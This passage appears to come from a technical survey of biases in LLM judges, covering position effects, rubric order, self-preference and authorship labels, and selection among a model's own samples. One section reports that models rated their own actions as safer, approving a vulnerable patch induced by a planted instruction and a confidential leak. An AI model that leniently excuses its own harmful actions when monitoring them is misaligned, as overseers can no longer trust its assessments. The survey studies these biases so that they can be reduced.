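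In a second version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. As with other judges that explain first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the labels, raising any probability below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowering any above 0.6 to 0.6. Limits of 0.2 and 0.8 had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more.

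A label of 0.999 trains the preference model towards a log-odds gap of 6.9 between the two responses, while a label of 0.6 trains it towards a gap of only 0.41. Since nearly all the original probabilities were extreme, the clamped labels still recorded which response won but almost nothing about how close the decision was. Clamping can't correct a verdict that depended on which slot each response was in, but it limits how much the preference model learns from that verdict.

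Written reasoning can also make order effects more extreme. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), removing the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the scores from the two orders, even when the mean absolute difference rose. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the reasoning seems to have produced more pairs whose scores changed drastically with the order.

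Bai and colleagues do not describe a second run with the responses swapped in the main text or appendices, and they report one comparison per prompt. Any preference for the first slot or the letter A would have affected the labels. Because both responses came from the same model, neither slot should have held better answers on average, so the bias would have acted mostly as noise. The worked examples could have added another bias, since four of the six in the version with written reasoning end by choosing (B).

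The researchers varied one line of the prompt, the principle, which they drew at random for each comparison. Some of the 16 principles differ in little more than wording, while others add criteria such as suitability for families or not sounding preachy. The same principle applied to both responses in a pair, and varying it required no extra calls. The averaging happened later, when the preference model was trained on comparisons made under all 16.

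Bai and colleagues found that using several principles made the preference model notably more robust than using one throughout. They call the finding qualitative and give no figures, and the benefit may come from varying the criteria as much as from varying the wording. In the earlier revision stage, the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

The content of the principles also seemed to affect the trained model. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction appeared to help.

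### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

A candidate that the judge rates alone has no rival before or after it, but the prompt often contains a different list. A rubric describes what each score means, and the judge picks one of the descriptions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list affects the rating. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who fitted slot bonuses to judges.) They gave six open judges stories, summaries and chatbot answers to rate, and listed the five scores in ten orders:

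```
Forward rotations     Reverse rotations
1 2 3 4 5             5 4 3 2 1
2 3 4 5 1             4 3 2 1 5
3 4 5 1 2             3 2 1 5 4
4 5 1 2 3             2 1 5 4 3
5 1 2 3 4             1 5 4 3 2
```

The researchers call this balanced permutation. It balances the position of each score but, unlike the Williams designs described earlier, not which scores are next to each other. Each score appears twice in every position, so a judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever ratings the answers deserved.

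When judging summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked the two about equally often. In a rubric that runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last position raises ratings, much like the lenient template in the table above. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five score levels and stronger with two or nine.

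To see whether removing the bias improved the ratings, the researchers averaged ten ratings per answer in three ways, over the balanced orders, over ten random orders, and over ten runs of one fixed order. The balanced orders correlated detectably better with human ratings than the fixed order did in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset that had them, and detectably worse in none. GPT-OSS-20B, which has a strong bias, gained 0.075 and 0.083 in correlation on the two datasets, while GPT-OSS-120B gained about 0.02 on each.

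Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues conclude that permutation improves agreement with people mainly when the judge is strongly biased, but their results fit this only loosely. Gemma-3-12B was clearly biased on stories, yet permutation did not improve its agreement there. On summaries, agreement rose by 0.050 for Qwen3.5-9B and by 0.027 for Gemma-3-27B, which was far more biased.

Some of the gain may come from finer scores rather than less bias. At temperature 0, ten runs of one prompt give almost the same whole number, while the scores from ten different orders can average to a fraction such as 3.6. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten.

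The order can also change which answer a developer selects. When balanced averages replaced ratings from the fixed order, the highest-rated of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Whole-number ratings often tie, so some of these changes may come from the averages breaking ties.

A prompt that asks for several ratings at once also lists the criteria in some order. The researchers rotated that order and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, when Qwen3.5-9B rated summaries. Asking about each criterion in its own prompt would avoid the problem but take more model calls.

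### Telling the judge to ignore the order

The MT-Bench template from Zheng and colleagues includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but it didn't prevent the bias. In Li and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction made most judges less consistent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends telling the judge that its evaluation "should not be influenced by the order" of the responses.

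Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that telling judges to ignore the order of the score options had almost no effect. They compared this instruction with other changes to the rubric prompt by measuring the spread of the judge's position preferences in log-odds. A value below 1 means less bias than with the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Spread relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.99 |
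| Step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Second rating after seeing the first | 0.94 |
| Worked reference points for both ends of the scale | 0.66 |
| Scores described in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |

Only the reference points made much difference, and a significant position preference remained in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset even then.

An instruction may fail to remove position bias because of how language models process text. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias to two parts of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Causal attention lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so the second answer's internal representation can depend on the first answer, but the first's can't depend on the second. Position embeddings encode where each token is, and the most common type gives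 nearby text more weight. An instruction doesn't remove either mechanism, but a model could still learn to compensate for them, so some instruction might work.

Wang and colleagues changed the model's internal mechanisms instead. Their method, PINE, lets the model use each answer when processing the other, and assigns positions by the model's attention to each answer rather than by their order in the prompt. They prove that the output is then the same in either order. PINE consistently raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points in judging pairs of reasoning answers. It requires extra computation and access to the model's internals, so a developer who can change only the prompt can't use it.

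### One template or several

The score of answer i under template k can be written as:

score = q_i + o_k + e_ik

Here q_i is the answer's average score across possible templates, o_k is the template's offset, and e_ik is the template's additional effect on that answer. With one fixed template, o_k is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. Repeating the prompt doesn't remove the error e_ik. Averaging over m templates divides its typical size by √m if the errors are independent, so four templates would halve it.

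Every candidate has to go through the same set of templates. In the example with four answers, giving P the strict template and Q the lenient one would score P at 7 and Q at 8, even though P is the better answer. Bai and colleagues chose principles at random but avoided this problem because they applied each draw to both responses in a pair.

Averaging ratings across prompt wordings helped in Subasic and colleagues' experiments. On the three datasets with human ratings, the mean rating from five wordings had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Keeping only the ratings on which more than half the wordings agreed raised the correlation above 0.6 on two of the datasets. But on graded scales, a majority agreed in only 59% of cases, and a developer who has to choose among candidates can't discard the rest.

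The researchers didn't test whether five runs of one wording would have helped as much. A rubric experiment by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues suggests they wouldn't at temperature 0, where repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders. Repeated runs at a higher temperature might help more.

To save calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority verdict across the wordings. They estimate that this reduces the average from five calls to about two. But they calculated this as if every first verdict would match, and on graded scales only 44% did. If the classifier's error rates are the same on those scales, the average there is about three calls.

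For pairwise scoring, a second call is probably better used to swap the order of the answers than to try a new wording. Rewording lowered agreement by less than 5 points on Bellibatlu and colleagues' two pairwise tasks, far below the flip rates on the *Guardian* summaries, although the items and judges were different. With four calls, a developer can run two wordings in both orders, which cancels each wording's slot bonus before the results are averaged. Ratings of single answers have no answer order to swap, and rewording can lower agreement more, so extra calls are better used on other wordings or rubric orders.

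## Experiments that change who is named as the author

Swapping the positions of two answers doesn't cancel self-preference, the term a in the algebra above, because each answer keeps its wording in either slot. Researchers study this bias by swapping the authorship labels instead. To measure the label's effect, they have the judge score the same text twice, once with a statement that the judge wrote it and once with a statement that another model did. A developer who only wants to remove the effect can leave the label out and doesn't need a second run.

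A complete experiment crosses the real author with the stated one:

| | Label names the judge | Label names another model |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the judge | True label | False label |
| Text by another model | False label | True label |

The two cells in a row contain the same text, so any difference between them comes from the label. The two cells in a column contain different texts, so a difference between them mixes self-preference with real differences in quality. Most of the disagreement in this research is about how to separate self-preference from quality.

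### Summaries with reversed labels

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then saw pairs containing one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the researchers asked it which summary was better and which it had written. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of each pair. This mattered because reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58% and Llama 2's on 89%.

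GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. It also preferred them more strongly than people did. Human raters chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 examples, both models passed 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their recognition. The researchers take this as evidence that recognition contributes to the preference, but accept that a correlation doesn't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the models had learned to answer a two-option prompt by naming their own summary, and did the same when given a similar prompt about quality.

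A simpler test labelled the summaries in each pair with their sources, either correctly or in reverse. On XSUM, reversing the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so each favoured the summary labelled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail, reversing the labels made no clear difference to either model. Llama 2 showed no clear difference on either dataset, but its choices depended so heavily on the order of the summaries that a label effect would have been hard to detect.

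Later work disagrees about how well models recognise themselves. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed ten models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to name the author from a list of ten, they did about as well as chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts.

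A single text is harder to identify than one of a pair, and GPT-4 in the earlier study also denied writing nearly all the summaries it was shown one at a time. A model may also process its own text differently without being able to name the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, while models read text by various authors. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The gap was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (natural-log units) at 70 billion.

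### Real model names

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used the names of real models as labels. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. All three then judged the posts with no labels, with correct labels and with two sets of false labels. The table shows how often each model chose its own post as the best of three. The last column gives the results for one of the two sets of false labels.

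| Judge | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |

The posts are the same across each row, so the name alone moved some results by 40 points. All three judges chose posts more often when they were labelled "Claude" and less often when they were labelled "Gemini", so they weren't simply favouring their own name. Gemini chose its own posts less often when they were correctly labelled, and Claude chose its own posts 54% of the time when they were labelled "ChatGPT", more often than with no label. The models in *Know Thyself?* similarly associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude when explaining their guesses.

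Because the labels were real names, Claude's extra votes for posts labelled "Claude" could come from self-preference or from the name's reputation. The posts also kept their authors' style, so a judge might have recognised its own work under a false name. The experiment used only ten titles. Votes also exaggerate the effect, since a small change in opinion can change which of three close posts comes first. When the same judges rated coherence, informativeness and conciseness, labels changed the ratings by at most 12 points out of 100.

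### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Chae and colleagues removed both confounds by using labels without names and giving the judges nothing that a model had written. They used 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 most useful constraints for a story, repeating the task 30 times. All 300 sets drew on the same fixed sentences, so none had a model's style. A simple classifier could still identify the model that chose a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

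The same ten models then rated every set three times, without labels, on scales from 1 to 7. The criteria were originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the constraints depend on each other) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap (1.09 points), but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B rated its own sets 0.90 points lower than other models' sets.

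To allow for such differences, the researchers fitted this model:

score = β₀ + β_S × (1 if the judge made the set, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + set

The last three terms account for how strict each judge is, how good each model's sets are, and the quality of the individual set, which leaves β_S to measure self-preference. With all ten judges, β_S was 0.18 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 had each given one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Without these two judges, β_S fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

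Dropping two judges to reach zero invites suspicion, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the size of self-preference differ between them. Average self-preference was again not significant on any criterion. But it varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, which is large for ratings on this scale, so some judges may still have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down.

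For the label experiment, the researchers gave each judge 40 pairs, each with one of its own sets and one of another model's. The judge had earlier rated the two sets in each pair within 0.25 points of each other overall and within 1 point on each criterion. It now rated every set separately under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The table shows the average ratings.

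| | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own set | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's set | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, which raised ratings by about 0.43 points. The real author made almost no difference. The label's effect varied by criterion, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality.

Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised scores for "your own selection" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the first label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both, but more for the second. A developer who labels only the competitor's answer can therefore still bias the result.

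The effect was smaller and less uniform on real text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't a judge, rewrote them in a common style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The judges seem to have treated proposals labeled as their own as more original and less practical, rather than favoring them on every measure.

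In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labelling comments as written by a human, an AI or both barely affected how models assessed the logical fallacies in them. The same labels did affect people, who accepted more fallacies in comments labelled as wholly or partly human-written.

### Written answers without labels

The story experiment can't show whether self-preference also disappears for ordinary answers. The judges may not have detected the pattern that let a classifier identify the sets, and fixed sentences contain none of a model's own phrasing for it to favor.

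Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested written answers. Eight models from four families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with no names shown and the order shuffled. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

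If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. Every judge ranks the same answer, so writing well does not raise a model's bias score. The researchers also estimated how an answer's position in the list affected its rank and subtracted that effect.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the figure was 0.53 to 0.62. The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer labelled with its author's name, and the bias fell by only 0.094 places, so most of the preference was present without any label.

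This differs from the story experiment because written answers contain phrasing and medical opinions that may match the judge's own earlier output, and because the labels were model names, which a judge may not recognize as its own. In *Know Thyself?*, GPT-5 excluded its own name from the list of candidates on the grounds that GPT-5 was unreleased. An average near zero could also result from judges shifting in opposite directions, as Claude and Gemini did with the blog posts.

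### How much of the preference is justified

A judge that ranks its own answer above the others may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different winners, the researchers recorded a tie.

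In pairs from the maths set MATH500 with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs and the judge's own answer is wrong in 40. If it prefers its own answer in 86% of those 40 and in all of the other 960, it chooses its own answer about 994 times, and about 34 of those choices, or 3.5%, are bad. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across models, with stronger judges more accurate overall but more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

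Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that such errors show a preference for the self. A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Their test keeps the problem and the better answer but replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior one by another model:

excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer)

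If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal. Roytburg and colleagues applied this comparison to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The table gives some of the results in percent, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Picks its own | Picks the other model's | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
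| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

On average, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 51% of the findings remained statistically significant. These figures are from the version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and differ from those in earlier versions. The conference's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes 89.6% as the share of reported cases without real self-preference. That is a different quantity, and it doesn't fit with half the findings remaining significant.

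The 89.6% appears to be a plain average of the percentage reductions across 50 combinations of judge and dataset. In 16 of these, the reduction was over 100% because the judge preferred the other model's inferior answer to its own. Counting these as 100% would lower the average only to about 85%, so the conclusion holds. But an average over many small models is weak evidence about a large one. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the original figure remained on the three tasks from Chen and colleagues, though its maths result is based on only 20 wrong answers.

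The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with the original finding on summaries, since GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own. Here GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, and its judgments may differ from those of human raters.

The dispute is partly about what to count as bias. If a judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge may approve both wrong answers, and the baseline removes this from the measured bias. That is correct for testing whether the judge favours itself. It does not help a developer who needs the right answer, because the wrong answer wins whether the judge favours itself or shares the mistake, and it wins whichever order the answers are shown in.

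Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality. Two outside models rated answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated ratings within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

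LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer on 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own on 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero. This fits the large differences between judges in the story experiment, and it means a developer can't assume the direction of a judge's bias.

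A judge that scores near zero can still be unreliable. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but it chose its own answer in both orders on only 0.7% of pairs and the designated answer in both orders on another 0.7%. Because of order effects, it almost never picked a consistent winner, so the score could not reveal any self-preference.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels in which no judge scores its own output, cites a finding by Pombal and colleagues that judges favour answers from their own model family even when they follow a rubric. Replacing the judge with another model from the same family may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

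### Actions in the model's own turn

A prompt can imply that a model wrote a piece of text, without saying so, by placing the text in the assistant's turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code patches and of actions such as forwarding an email. In the baseline, the user presented the patch or action in a new conversation. In the other formats, it came from the assistant, either in an earlier turn or in the same response as the rating.

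The models rated the same actions as safer and more correct when those actions appeared as the assistant's own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code patch presented this way, even though it contained a vulnerability that a planted instruction had led the model to write. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

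The format also made the model's ratings worse at separating patches that pass their tests from patches that fail. AUROC, the probability that a passing patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. The format raised ratings most for failing patches. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

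Stating the author in words had little effect. When the user presented the patch and the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, the average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. This is compatible with the story experiment, where Chae and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Their effect is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 points here is 5%. A stated label can have a small effect on both tasks, and the layout of the conversation can have a much larger one.

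The effect was strongest when the model had written the action itself. Placing other models' patches in the assistant's turn often changed nothing, and AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A developer who tests a self-scoring template on other models' answers could therefore find no problem and still get inflated scores when the model scores its own answers. However, in one set of computer-use scenarios, placing actions in the assistant's turn lowered some risk ratings even though the models hadn't produced any of the actions.

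In self-scoring, copying each candidate into a new conversation as material from the user removes the implied authorship label. This takes some extra computation because the judge can't reuse its computation from writing the candidate.

### Disguising the author with a few words

If judges favour text they recognise, changing the text slightly might reduce that bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, first posted in December 2025, using questions about long passages. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with a short reason. Judges compared their own answers with other models' in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts on pairs where exactly one answer was correct. They were most interested in the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

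Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The table shows percentages for four of the nine judges. Accuracy covers only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. Recognition is how often the judge correctly identified its own answer overall.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
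|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points, but three of the four judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The change can also make a judge abandon a correct answer. Over all pairs, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, and fell for the other three. DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points.

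Mahbub and Feng attribute the gain to weaker self-recognition, and the two were correlated across wrong answers (0.63). Mistral's results don't fit this explanation well, because it gained the most in accuracy but almost always attributed its own answer to the other model, with or without the synonyms. Familiarity may explain the gain better. Ansari and colleagues cite a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges give predictable text higher scores than people do. An unexpected synonym makes an answer less predictable, whether or not the judge can name its author.

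The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. With the difference in style gone, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. It tended to pick the same answer when asked which one it had written. This also weakens the correlation of 0.63 as evidence for recognition, since agreeing with an answer can lead the judge both to prefer it and to claim it as its own.

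A further test swapped the reasoning attached to the judge's option and the competitor's option. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when their own reasoning supported it. Style and agreement can therefore favor different options, and these models sometimes chose the one written in their own style over the one that matched their own answer.

Synonym replacement is also awkward to use because the developer has to know which answer is the judge's own and alter only that one before every comparison. Mahbub and Feng didn't test altering both answers.

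### What hiding the author can remove

Leaving out authorship labels has no downside and removes their effects, which ranged from a fraction of a point on a rating scale to a different winner among the blog posts. In pointwise self-scoring, a "your own" label on every candidate could act like the lenient template described earlier and let more answers pass a fixed threshold. To hide the author completely, the developer also has to move the candidates out of the assistant's turn.

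Judges can favour their own text even when the label is hidden. The medical judges saw no names and still favoured their own answers by more than one place in the ranking. When the candidates come from different models, using a judge from an unrelated family avoids direct self-preference. Mahbub and Feng recommend excluding any model under evaluation from judging, and they also suggest a majority vote among several judges. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria and taking the majority. However, they compared this with rating each answer separately, so the switch to pairwise scoring may explain some of the reduction.

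A judge's agreement with its own claims is the hardest part of self-preference to remove. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference cannot be eliminated completely, because the judge would have to decide without relying on its own assessment of what is correct.

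## Choosing among a model's own samples at inference time

When one model writes all the candidates, a uniform preference for its own writing does not change their ranking, because it favors each candidate equally. The model still has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the order in which it reads them can affect its choice.

### What selection can gain

Pass@1 is a model's average accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@N is the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one of two problems on 40% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 is 20%. With eight attempts, it has a 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%, chance of solving the first problem at least once, so its pass@8 is 49%. A judge that always picked a correct answer when there was one would score 49%, while picking at random would score 20%.

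The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 is large even for frontier models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, pass@5 is 13.0 points higher than pass@1 for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1 (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026, *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*).

A majority vote doesn't need a judge, but it works only when answers can match exactly, which rules out most code and prose. It also fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. On one maths contest problem that Buvanesh and colleagues examined, 45 of 128 samples gave the right answer and 67 gave the same wrong one.

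### A knockout tournament with both orders

The selector in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* runs a knockout tournament among eight answers, with five judges voting on each match. The judges are copies of one model with different instructions, such as looking for calculation mistakes or checking edge cases, and each may answer "no preference". Each judge compares the two answers in both orders, and if its verdicts disagree, the software assigns its vote at random.

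A full tournament takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls. Having the same five judges approve or reject each answer separately takes 40 calls, and the prompts are shorter. The tournament can therefore use up to about four times as many input tokens.

The researchers found that, before any correction, GPT-5-mini as judge chose the first answer in 32% to 36% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's answers, depending on the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 43% to 49% of comparisons between Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These figures imply a minimum flip rate. Leaving abstentions aside, a judge that picks the first slot 32% of the time must pick the second slot in both orders on at least 36% of pairs.

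The direction of the bias also depended on which model wrote the answers. On problems from HMMT, a maths contest, GPT-5-mini chose the first slot 35% of the time for GPT-5.2's answers and 68% of the time for Qwen3-8B's. A correction fitted to one model's answers would have made the bias worse on the other's.

In the main experiments, small models judged answers from other, mostly larger models. In a further test, two small models judged their own answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right. AIME is another maths contest, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions, and the chess task asks for a legal destination square.

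| Model and test | Majority vote | Separate approvals | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME | 88.0 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HMMT | 37.6 | 32.3 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, chess | 62.7 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, AIME | 53.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, HMMT | 25.8 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
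| GPT-5-mini, chess | 43.7 | 49.0 | 53.3 |

The tournament came first in every row, though it beat a majority vote by only one problem out of 93 with Gemini on HMMT. The results don't show how much the second order contributed, because every tournament in the paper uses it. Even with both orders, selection among Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers did worse than a majority vote on all four of these tests when the researchers replaced the five aspects with five repeats of one general question about which solution was better.

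The random vote also throws away what the second call could add. Let p₁ be the chance that a judge picks X when X comes first, and p₂ the chance when X comes second. If the judge never abstains, X gets its vote with probability:

p₁p₂ + ½ × [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Judging a pair in both orders and assigning the vote at random when the two judgments disagree gives X the vote with the same probability as a single call in a randomly chosen order, but takes twice as many calls. Treating a disagreement as an abstention would be more useful. If two of five judges choose X in both orders and the other three contradict themselves, random votes give Y the match one time in eight, whereas abstentions always give it to X. The researchers write in an appendix that they discard order-dependent judgments, but in their description of the method they assign those votes at random.

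### V1 and its single order

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, compare each pair in one order only. The model reads two of its own answers, reasons about them and rates both from 1 to 10. A candidate's score is its share of wins, with each comparison weighted by the difference between the two ratings:

weight = max(|rating 1 − rating 2| / 9, 0.1)

A 9–2 win has a weight of 0.78 and a 5–6 loss a weight of 0.11, so a candidate with one of each scores 0.78 / 0.89, or about 0.88. The software first compares each candidate with at least two others. It then uses the remaining calls to compare candidates with similar scores, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. Sixteen candidates take up to 48 comparisons.

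The paper doesn't mention position bias or swapping. After one call on a pair, the software marks both orders as seen. The published pseudocode for the later rounds lists the higher-ranked candidate first, as Solution A. If the prompts follow that order, a judge that favours the first slot keeps helping the candidate that is already ahead.

The pairing rule adds to the risk because it selects close pairs, where a slot bonus is most likely to decide the winner. The weights partly offset this, since a one-point bonus that turns a tie into a win gives that win a weight of only 0.11.

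Comparing answers in only one order still worked better than rating them separately. On the CodeContests programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 73.3% with V1 and 66.1% with separate ratings. When each method used 64 calls in total, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% on programming tests with V1 and 33% with separate ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 33.3% of 300 real software bugs with V1 and 28.3% with separate ratings.

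Singh and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ratings that reach the top of the scale. On one programming problem, all 16 answers scored 10 out of 10 when each was rated alone. The software broke the tie by taking the first answer, which happened to be the only correct one. Sample order can therefore decide the outcome even when the judge sees one answer at a time. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

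### Errors that more scoring can't remove

Spending more calls on the same candidates helps only with some errors. Buvanesh and colleagues separate these errors with a measure called ranking error, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the incorrect one scores at least as high. If p is the probability that the judge misranks a given pair, its expected error splits into two parts:

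p = p² + p(1 − p)

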